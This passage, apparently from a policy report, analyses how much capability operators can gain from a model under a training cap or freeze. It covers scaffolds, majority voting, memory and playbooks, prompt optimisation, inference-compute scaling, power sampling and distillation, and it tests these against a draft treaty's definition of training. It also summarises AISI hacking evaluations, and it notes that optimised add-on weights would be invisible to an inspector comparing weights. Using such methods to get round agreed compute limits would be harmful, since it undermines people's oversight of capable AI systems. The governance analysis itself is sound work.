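Wang and colleagues found large gains on unfamiliar tasks when models could revise their own scaffolds. In ARC-AGI-3 games, an agent has to discover the rules by playing. With the same number of moves, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 with one it could revise as it played. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Part of the gain came from stored memory, but the models also wrote new tools, such as one that compares successive game frames.

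Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, asked whether a better scaffold lets a model solve new tasks or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B predict the criminal charges in 100 legal cases, with 64 tries at each. An automatically improved scaffold raised the success rate on a single try by 25 percentage points, which put the model 16 points ahead of the much larger gpt-oss-120B with the original scaffold. But the share of cases it solved at least once in 64 tries rose only from 53% to 56%, while the larger model reached 60%.

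Most of that improvement was elicitation. It still matters in practice, because a right answer that appears once in 64 tries is of little use to someone who cannot recognise it. The training compute of gpt-oss-120B exceeds the limit in the MIRI draft, so on this task a better scaffold improved single-try performance more than a much larger model did.

A scaffold can also make new tasks possible by giving the model information it lacked. One question in the study by Kim and colleagues was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold searched twice with nearly the same words, never found the relevant page, and failed all 128 times. The improved one used the name from the first search in the second, and the model answered correctly 122 times. On hard questions of this type, however, none of the 40 scaffolds from one scaffold search let the small model match one four times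 its size.

### Splitting a task into steps and voting

Long tasks are difficult because a single mistake can ruin them. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 0.004% chance (0.99^1000) of completing 1,000 steps without error.

Suppose the scaffold splits the task into its steps, puts each step to three copies of the model, and follows the majority. A step then fails only if at least two copies are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

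3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The whole task now has about a 0.9997^1000, or 74%, chance of success, which rises to 99% with five copies. The scaffold does this without changing the weights, using only three or five times as much computation.

In practice, the copies share the same weights and read the same prompt, so their errors are not independent. Suppose that each copy is right on 99% of steps, but that on one step in 1,000 every copy makes the same mistake, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous. If the remaining errors are independent, three votes give a success rate of only about 29% on a 1,000-step task, and more votes cannot raise it above 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

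Voting would not have helped on the *Blow Out* question, an extreme case in which all 128 attempts failed. In Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about a related problem: a model checking its work within the same conversation tends to repeat its earlier reasoning. A fresh conversation removes the earlier reasoning from view, but the model still has the same weights.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. The scaffold gave each move to a separate agent, discarded answers that showed warning signs, and kept asking until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. It completed the puzzle without a mistake.

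The puzzle suits the method unusually well because a known procedure solves it, so the scaffold can split the task into steps in advance. Each step also has one short correct answer, which makes answers easy to compare. Someone writing a legal brief or designing an experiment often cannot say what the steps are until the work is under way, and two good answers may look quite different. Voting can make a model far more dependable on routine work, but it does not determine what the steps should be.

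### Whether newer models absorb their scaffolds

Many AI developers expect scaffolds to matter less as models improve, because training teaches the model to do what the scaffold once did. For example, developers now train models to reason at length without a step-by-step prompt. Consistent with this view, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that the best and worst scaffolds on SWE-bench were almost 16 points apart for GPT-4o, but only about four points apart for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Wang and colleagues add that a command-line tool and a basic prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve.

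The spread on SWE-bench may be narrower partly because the Opus models already scored above 73%, which left little room for a better scaffold to raise their scores. On Terminal-Bench 2, the best and worst scaffolds were about 24 points apart for both the strong Opus 4.6 and the weak Haiku 4.5. On CORE-Bench, Claude Code helped the newer Opus model and hurt the older one.

Whether training can replace a scaffold seems to depend on what the scaffold supplies. Training can teach a model to plan before acting or to check its own work, but it can't give the model a larger context window or the contents of a document that nobody has provided. Training can also make a model more dependent on a particular scaffold, if the Princeton team is right that Anthropic tuned its models to Claude Code.

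Under a strict freeze, developers can no longer train a model to do what its scaffold does for it, or to use a new scaffold. The operator therefore has to keep supplying whatever the model lacked when it was frozen, and must fit any new scaffold to the model. Automated search can do this fitting with little effort.

How much scaffolding helps also depends on when the model was frozen. A model frozen in 2026 has already been trained extensively to use tools, so a better general-purpose scaffold may add little on ordinary programming tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that a better scaffold could add much more on tasks unlike those in the model's training.

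A cap would also let scaffold improvements accumulate. The Princeton team notes that developers must constantly rework scaffolds as new models appear. If the models stopped changing, each improvement would stay useful, and engineers could keep refining scaffolds for the same weights for as long as the agreement lasted. Current experiments typically run for hours or days on models that are soon out of date, so they provide little evidence of how much a decade of such work would add.

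## Memory and other learning that leaves the weights alone

A system can get better through ordinary use, without anyone rewriting its scaffold. If the scaffold records what happened on earlier tasks and puts the useful parts into later prompts, the model repeats fewer of its mistakes even though its weights don't change, so it is misleading to call the system "frozen".

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of learning from experience, describes a system at step n by a pair (θₙ, sₙ), where θ is the weights and s is whatever else carries over, such as stored notes. Training changes θ, whereas learning through memory updates sₙ to sₙ₊₁ and leaves the weights unchanged (θₙ₊₁ = θₙ).

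### From a record to a lesson

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory built for agents that browse websites and repair software. The memory starts empty, and the agent follows the same steps on every task.

1. The scaffold searches the memory for the past tasks most similar to the new one and copies their lessons into the model's instructions.
2. The model attempts the task while the scaffold records each step.
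3. A model reads the record and judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the right answer.
4. The model writes several lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. A success yields a strategy and a failure yields a warning.
5. The scaffold adds the lessons to the memory.

On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% and cut the average number of steps from 9.7 to 8.3. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 54.0% to 57.4%. The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on a set of shopping tasks, but simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90% gave similar results.

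A memory can also hold reusable code. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model build a "playbook" of short entries, some with code ready to run. Separate copies of the same model attempted tasks, drew lessons from the attempts and turned the lessons into entries, so no stronger model supplied the knowledge. Each entry had counters for how often it helped or misled. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email, the playbook raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. The score still reached 57.2% when the model practised without the correct answers, because it could see what had failed when it ran its code.

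### Comparisons with training on the same tasks

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared memory with training, using one model (Qwen3.5-9B) and the same 109 tasks. The tasks came from four environments: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The researchers scored each task before the agent could learn from it, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. The memory method simply put past attempts and their results in the prompt. The training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at one task and trains the model towards the better ones.

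Without learning, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. The best memory version raised this to 49.4%, a larger gain than either training method achieved alone. Memory and GRPO together reached 51.6%, so memory alone gave about 90% of the combined gain. Agents with memory looked up less information, but they often skipped inspecting the current task and checking their work. Adding GRPO partly restored those habits. Each environment had only 21 to 44 tasks, which probably favours memory, since reinforcement learning usually needs many attempts.

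*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a program of the same name that improves a prompt by trial and error. A model reads records of its attempts along with feedback, then proposes a new prompt. GEPA keeps the new prompt if it does better on a few tasks. To avoid getting stuck on one approach, GEPA draws on every prompt that is the best so far on at least one task. Across six benchmarks, it raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2% to 54.9% with about 3,900 attempts per benchmark. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains weights, reached 48.9% with 24,000 attempts.

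GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six benchmarks. The exception was AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where GRPO reached 38% and GEPA 32%. GEPA received more detailed feedback than GRPO, which works from a numerical score. On a question-answering benchmark, for instance, GEPA's feedback named the documents that the search had missed. Some of its advantage may therefore be due to better feedback rather than to learning in text.

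*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that imitates GRPO without updating the weights. Instead, the model compares its good and bad attempts and edits a list of written lessons. Learning from 100 practice problems cost about $18, and the model with these lessons got higher AIME scores than models whose training had cost $10,000 or more. But it had 671 billion weights, while the trained models had 32 billion. The table separates the effect of the method from that of the model. All the models could run code.

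| Model | Method | Learning cost | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Written lessons | $18 | 80.0% → 82.7% | 67.9% → 73.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Written lessons | $4 | 29.1% → 33.5% | 19.5% → 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Weight training (ReTool) | $10,000 | 29.6% → 67.0% | 23.1% → 49.3% |

The two 32-billion-weight models started from nearly the same scores. Written lessons added 4 to 6 points, while training added 26 to 37. Written lessons came out ahead in the headline comparison mainly because they were used with a much better model.

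These results suggest that memory works best when the model lacks facts about its surroundings, such as how a database is organised, and that training works better when the model lacks reasoning skill. This rule is rough, because Mirtaheri and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which weight updates worked better than in-context learning for following adversarial instructions, a task that doesn't obviously depend on reasoning skill.

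### Where learning in context stops

Stored experience has to fit into the prompt, where old and new lessons share limited space. The learned contexts in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens. A model asked to shorten its notes can lose most of their content. In one AppWorld run with an earlier memory method, the model rewrote 18,282 tokens of notes as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without any notes. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by editing single entries. Cost is less of an obstacle, because a provider can reuse its processing of text that stays the same between calls. In their test with GPT-5.1, this cut input costs by 82.6%.

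Bad lessons also do harm. On a test of labelling financial terms, where nothing in the task reveals a mistake, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% without the playbook. The playbook lowered the score to 67.3% when the model learned on the job without correct answers, and raised it to 76.7% when the model had them. Retrieval can also introduce errors, because a similarity search can return a lesson from a task that only looks similar.

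Lessons often transfer poorly. On a small set of tasks spanning several websites, an older method that stores whole routines lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 10.3% to 3.4%. ReasoningBank's more general lessons raised it from 10.3% to 13.8%. On Mind2Web, another browsing benchmark, those lessons raised the share of individual steps done correctly in unfamiliar domains from 31.9% to 36.6%, but the share of tasks with every step correct rose only from 1.0% to 1.6%.

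The method also depends on what the model can already do. Cai and colleagues infer this from QwQ-32B, whose score on a web-search test fell from 27.5% to 25.5% with written lessons, a difference of only one question out of 51. Their maths results are better evidence. Qwen2.5-72B started at 13.5% and 9.6% on the two AIME papers and gained less than two points on each.

### Four cases under a definition of training

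The MIRI draft defines training as the optimisation of an AI's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". A developer therefore cannot escape the definition by avoiding gradients, the calculations normally used to determine which way to adjust each weight. The definition applies only to optimising parameters, which the draft describes as specifications of how information passes through a neural network.

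| Change | What changes | Optimisation | Training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A longer prompt | Text | None needed | No |
| A growing memory store | Text and code | Loose: the system adds lessons and may prune them | No |
| An optimised prompt | Text | Yes, a search for a higher score | No |
| A small add-on set of weights | Numbers inside the network's calculations | Yes, usually with gradients | Probably |

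Prompt optimisation comes closest to training, but it doesn't count as training because the draft excludes prompting. Like automated scaffold search, GEPA resembles training in form but leaves the weights unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues even group prompts and weights together as "learnable parameters" in their mathematics.

Add-on weights are harder to classify. The usual kind, called LoRA, is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the original ones stay fixed. Another kind is still closer to a prompt. When a model reads text, each layer turns every token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses as it processes later tokens. In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) used gradients to optimise a short series of keys and values directly, then placed it ahead of the user's text.

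The draft is better read as counting this method as training, even though the paper's subtitle describes it as teaching models to reason "without weight updates" and the original weights stay fixed. The draft defines an AI as a "computational system", which could include the add-on, and the optimised numbers help specify how information passes through the network. A treaty should say explicitly that this is training, because an inspector who compared the original weights with a reference copy would find no difference.

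Counting the add-on as training might change little in practice. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. A model with 7 billion weights, the size of one that Gupta and colleagues used, would have to train on about 240 billion tokens to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which the draft's oversight begins. A strict freeze, however, would forbid the add-on at any size.

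Whether a method changes text or parameters does not predict the size of its effect. A prompt full of worked examples becomes a series of keys and values inside the network, and such a series can also be optimised directly. On GSM8K, an optimised series scored 44.8 points higher than the best prompt of examples. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it reached 41.9% and beat ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, though it brought no improvement on AIME. Whether a method uses gradients does not predict the size of its effect either, since GEPA beat GRPO on most benchmarks without using any.

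The line does match some other differences between learned text and add-on weights. People can read a playbook and delete an entry, which they cannot do with add-on weights, so learned text is easier to supervise. It is also harder to contain, because it moves easily between models. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

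### Defining training by its effect

A treaty could instead count any lasting improvement from experience as training. That definition is close to how *Continual Learning Exam* describes continual learning, and it would cover ReasoningBank, playbooks and GEPA. It would also cover an assistant that remembers a user's allergy, a company that adds resolved complaints to its chatbot's manual, and a programmer who rewords a prompt after a bad answer. But it would miss an equally effective prompt that an expert wrote on the first attempt, because no experience with the system went into it.

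The draft's FLOP limits would not separate serious cases from trivial ones. The $18 run by Cai and colleagues processed about 45 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses roughly 37 billion of its weights for each token, at about two operations per weight, so the run took at most around 3 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 1/3,000 of the lowest limit. A functional definition would need a different threshold, such as a measured gain in a dangerous ability, which somebody would have to test for.

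A narrower version would count only automated searches for a higher score. It would cover GEPA and not the allergy note, but it would also cover a shop whose software tests two wordings of a prompt on customers and keeps the one that sells more. It might not cover ReasoningBank, because its agent collects lessons without searching for the set that scores best.

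## Spending more computation on each answer

Scaffolds and memory change what a model reads, but an operator can also let the model compute for longer on the same prompt before it answers. Game-playing programs did this long before language models could. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) note in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played far better when it searched through possible continuations than when its network picked a move without searching, even though the weights were the same.

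### Longer reasoning, repeated sampling and guided search

The simplest way to use more computation on an answer is to let the model reason longer. It writes out intermediate steps, then checks and revises them before answering. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the model has to work through them in sequence.

In repeated sampling, the model answers the same question many times from scratch. The answers differ because the model picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it computes. The attempts can run in parallel, but the operator needs a way to choose among them.

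In guided search, the model proposes several possible next steps, a scorer rates each partial solution, and the model continues only from the best ones. Snell, Lee and colleagues built such a scorer for school competition maths in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024). They had a model finish partial solutions many times, used the results to estimate how promising each step was, and trained a second model to predict those estimates.

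Snell and colleagues found that revising a first attempt worked better on easy questions, where that attempt is usually on the right track. Fresh attempts or guided search worked better on harder questions, where the model may need a different approach. Matching the method to the difficulty of the question gave the same accuracy as plain repeated sampling with about a quarter of the computation. This figure somewhat overstates the saving, because they sampled 2,048 answers per question to find out how hard it was and didn't count that computation.

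### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 2% and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The chance passes 50% at 35 attempts and reaches about 98% at 200.

The formula applies to a single question, not to a benchmark average. A model that averages 2% might have a 2% chance on every question, or it might always solve 2% of the questions and never solve the rest, in which case more attempts add nothing. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave the small model Gemma-2B 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems. Its average success rate on one attempt was 0.02%. If it had had that chance on every problem,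 it would have solved about 86% of them in 10,000 attempts. It solved 7.1%, because it had almost no chance on most of the problems. The Pythia family of models, which had seen less code in training, solved none.

Letting a model attempt the same problem many times can produce large gains. Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than one attempt with GPT-4o, for less than a third of the price.

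### Selecting the right answer

These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt was right. To find the right attempt, an operator needs a verifier, which is a test, program or model that checks answers. Software often comes with tests, and a proof checker can confirm a formal mathematical proof. In those fields, the chance that at least one attempt is right is close to the chance of getting a usable answer.

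As right answers get rarer, a larger share of the answers an imperfect verifier accepts are wrong. Suppose a fraction p of attempts are right, and the verifier accepts all of these plus a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then p / (p + (1 − p)f). With f = 1%, this share is about two-thirds when p = 2%, but only about 9% when p = 0.1%. A verifier good enough for 100 attempts at a fairly hard problem may therefore be useless for 10,000 attempts at a very hard one.

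Without a verifier, the operator can take a majority vote. As the number of attempts grows, the result converges on the answer the model gives most often. A correct answer that the model reaches 2% of the time therefore wins only if every wrong answer is less common than that. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of competition maths problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Their best method for choosing an answer without checking it, whether by voting or with a model trained to score answers, raised the share of problems answered correctly only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

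### Trading training compute for inference compute

Researchers first studied inference compute as a substitute for a larger model. Snell and colleagues compared a small model given extra computation with one that had 14 times as many weights and answered once. How much extra the small model should get depends on how heavily people will use it. Each token takes about three times as much computation in training as in use. Suppose both models train on X tokens and the larger one will produce Y tokens over its lifetime. If the larger model has M times as many weights, the total computation is equal when the small model produces

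M + 3(M − 1)X/Y

times as many tokens. With M = 14 and Y equal to X, that is 53 times as many. If the models will produce only a tenth as many tokens as they trained on, it is 404 times. A lightly used model can thus afford a lot of thought for each question, whereas in heavy use the allowance falls towards 14.

On easy and medium-difficulty questions, the small model with extra computation often outperformed the larger model. On the hardest questions, extra computation helped very little, and it was better to put the resources into a larger model. Models of that time could not reliably revise their answers when simply asked to, so Snell and colleagues had fine-tuned their small model to do it, a step that a strict freeze would forbid.

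*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* cites a 2023 Epoch AI estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson that ten times the inference compute improved performance about as much as 3 to 10 times the training compute. The gains often levelled off after inference compute had grown by a few orders of magnitude. For a model trained at the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, the first tenfold increase in inference compute would improve performance about as much as raising training compute to between 3 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's later estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, roughly a threefold gain for 10 to 20 times as much text, is at the low end of the 3-to-10-times range.

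Later work found that extra computation could make up for even larger differences in model size on narrow tasks. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion weights, using search and a trained scorer, beat one with 405 billion on a maths benchmark. The best method varied with the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared methods on eight open-weight models and four sets of reasoning problems. No method was best in every case, but the best available result kept improving as the computation budget grew.

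Developers can also plan for heavy inference before they train a model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) concludes that a developer who knows how many attempts a model will get should train a smaller model on more text than the standard recipe recommends. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP of training compute could therefore choose a model suited to repeated sampling.

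These studies examine whether a given sum is better spent on training or on inference. Under a cap, nobody can lawfully train a larger model than the cap allows, so an operator with a valuable enough problem will pay for more inference even where training would have been far cheaper.

### Token budgets in current tests

The best recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports results from hacking exercises in which an agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, and a tool summarised earlier work whenever the conversation grew too long. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of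 the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

AISI later converted such results into time horizons like METR's, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. One exercise, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a whole network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million would have badly underrated these models, which is one reason Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, wants providers to declare the largest reasoning budget they allow.

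In the same analysis, which covered 289 hacking and software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose almost in proportion to the time a person would take. A task ten times as long needed roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A low budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, even if the model could have finished them with more tokens.

These budgets are far smaller than a training run's. With DeepSeek-V3.1, a 50-million-token attempt takes slightly more computation than the $18 learning run by Cai and colleagues. Long contexts could raise that severalfold, but the total would still be around a thousandth of the lowest training limit in the MIRI draft.

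McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks outside hacking. The table compares the usual budget in published tests with the much larger one the researchers allowed.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
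| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on software are small partly because the usual tests already allow a lot of computation. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems, each worth more than 8 percentage points.

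All these scores also assume that someone can recognise a correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit as many answers as it liked and counted the best one. In half the runs, they told the model whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. Even the 9 points depend on someone picking out the correct submission afterwards. When they counted only the model's last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a working repair kept it.

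The researchers also tested whether a fixed budget works better as one long attempt or ten short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the share of questions answered correctly at least once from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, splitting added about 3 points, and only when the total budget was near its maximum. A long task needs a certain number of tokens before an attempt can make progress, so ten short attempts may all fail where one long attempt would succeed.

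### How much of the gain comes from training

When AISI gave older and newer models the same kind of scaffold in its hacking tests, the newer ones gained more from a large compute budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 levelled off earlier on FrontierMath than their successors. The ability to benefit from millions of tokens therefore seems to come largely from training, and a strict freeze would fix it at the level the model had reached.

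The operator still decides how much of that ability to use. Many current models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason, and changing it does not alter the weights. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested the effect on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions came in groups of four slight variations, and the study measured how often a model answered all four correctly on four attempts each. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort. Low effort gave 78% of that improvement.

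The model could do this only because its developer had trained it to reason. A company whose model was frozen after this training keeps both the skill and the setting that controls it. If the model was frozen earlier, its operator would need another way to turn computation into better answers.

### Matching reinforcement learning by sampling alone

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) proposed a way to spend more computation on each answer from a base model, which has had pre-training but no reinforcement learning. They suspected that reinforcement learning mostly increases the probability of answers that were already likely. If so, an operator could get the same effect by choosing those answers more often.

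A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Karan and Du raise these probabilities to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Nobody can compute this for every possible answer, so they approximate it. The model first writes 192 tokens. A program then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and tends to keep the new version if the model assigns it a higher probability. After ten such rounds, the model writes the next 192 tokens.

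Low temperature, a standard setting, does something similar and needs no extra computation, but it works on only one token at a time. Suppose an answer can start with token A, which leads to one complete answer with a probability of 40%, or with token B, which leads to two complete answers with a probability of 25% each. Low temperature favours B because its two answers have a combined probability of 50%. Karan and Du's power sampling favours A because it leads to the most likely complete answer.

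They compared the methods with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning described earlier, on three benchmarks. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

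Power sampling came close to GRPO on maths and science and beat it on programming. It used no verifier, but it used nearly nine times the usual number of tokens. The results are less striking given that low temperature alone produced over three-quarters of the improvement on maths. The GRPO model had also trained only on maths problems, so the programming comparison tested how well that training carried over.

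*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling on harder problems. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's score on four years of the AIME mathematics competition from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling did not consistently improve AIME scores, and on MATH-500 it scored about 8 to 12 points lower than reinforcement learning for three models. It also left more AIME attempts without a final answer (22% instead of 12%), so the limit of 8,192 tokens per response may have lowered its scores.

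Zhang and colleagues then looked for what produced the gain from reinforcement learning. They generated text with the base model, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, was enough to recover 35%. The operator of a frozen model could also force an opening word, although Zhang and colleagues knew which word to use only because they had a trained model to imitate. Most of the gain came from later tokens, which they could reproduce only by running the trained model alongside the base model.

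Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, dispute the explanation for these results, not the results themselves. They show that with realistic amounts of computation, the sampling methods never get close to the probabilities they aim for. A simpler procedure gives most of the same gains. It runs several low-temperature attempts, pauses them at intervals, and replaces the less probable ones with copies of those the model rates most probable. Which explanation is right matters little for a permit, because both procedures improve an unchanged model.

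*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a version of the method that takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary sampling and is up to ten times faster than the original. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another that adjusts the exponent to each question and performs better than one with a fixed exponent. On present evidence, sampling alone can replace much of reinforcement learning on moderately hard maths, but not on problems that the base model rarely solves.

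The same research suggests that a model already trained by reinforcement learning has less to gain from repeated sampling. Karan and Du found that GRPO's advantage faded as the number of attempts grew, and *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* reports the same pattern. After training, the model found in one attempt answers that the base model would have needed several attempts to find. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer commercial models also generally gained less than older ones from splitting a budget into ten attempts. Operators of a model frozen in 2026 can therefore expect to gain more from long attempts than from many short ones.

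### Where extra computation stops helping

If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points, progress soon becomes expensive. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. At that rate, another 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens again, or 1.25 billion per attempt. AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so an attempt 25 times as large would cost between $250 and $1,500 at the same prices. That is too much to spend on everyday chatbot questions, but not on a hard problem that someone badly wants solved. Falling prices per token are also making larger budgets affordable for more people.

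AISI and its partner, the security company Irregular, calculated the average cost per success at different budgets. The cost fell at first, because very short attempts almost never succeed, and then rose as the extra tokens were wasted on attempts that had already gone wrong.

The number of chips sets another limit. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. More inference can therefore make a capped model much better on a few tasks, but not on every task at once.

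Extra attempts also help much less when nobody can check the answers. On HealthBench, ten short attempts raised the share of questions with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%. The researchers could identify the good answers because doctors had written a detailed marking guide for each question, which a patient asking for advice would not have. When models revised their answers on this benchmark without feedback, they often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

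Longer reasoning improves visual perception only slightly. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, mistakes in reading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position, made up 73% of all wrong answers. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort lifted its score on maths and symbol puzzles from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision questions rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, probably because more reasoning cannot correct a detail that the model has misread. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools, however, so a scaffold that let a model enlarge part of an image might help more than longer reasoning.

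## Training new models on a capped model's outputs

The remaining way to gain from a capped model is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of the old one (the teacher).

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In one form of distillation, the student learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token.

1. The developer gives both models the same text.
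2. At each position, both models compute their probabilities for the next token.
3. A loss function measures how badly the student's probabilities fit the teacher's.
4. An algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, while the teacher's weights stay as they are.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, use the standard loss. For one position it is

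L = −Σ p_T(a) log p_S(a),

where the sum runs over every token a, p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S is the student's.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and everything else 2%, while the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. If "everything else" counts as one token, the loss is about 0.60. It reaches its minimum, about 0.38, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student learns both that Canberra is the answer and that Sydney is the most likely mistake.

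To train a new model on a teacher's token probabilities, a developer needs the teacher's weights or an interface that returns those probabilities. Some methods use only the teacher's few most likely tokens at each position. It also helps if both models tokenize text the same way. For models from different families, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compares only the tokens on which both vocabularies agree.

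### Training on the teacher's written answers

The other form of distillation uses only text. The teacher answers a list of questions, the developer usually discards the bad answers, and the student trains on the rest. For a question x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σ log p_S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. The loss falls as the student comes to consider the teacher's answer more probable. In the Australian example, the student sees only the word "Canberra" and learns nothing about Sydney.

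Anyone who can buy answers from a closed model can train a new model on them, even if the provider's terms forbid it. However, Caparelli Piochi notes that some providers hide their models' reasoning, which leaves the buyer with less to train on.

### DeepSeek-R1's students and s1

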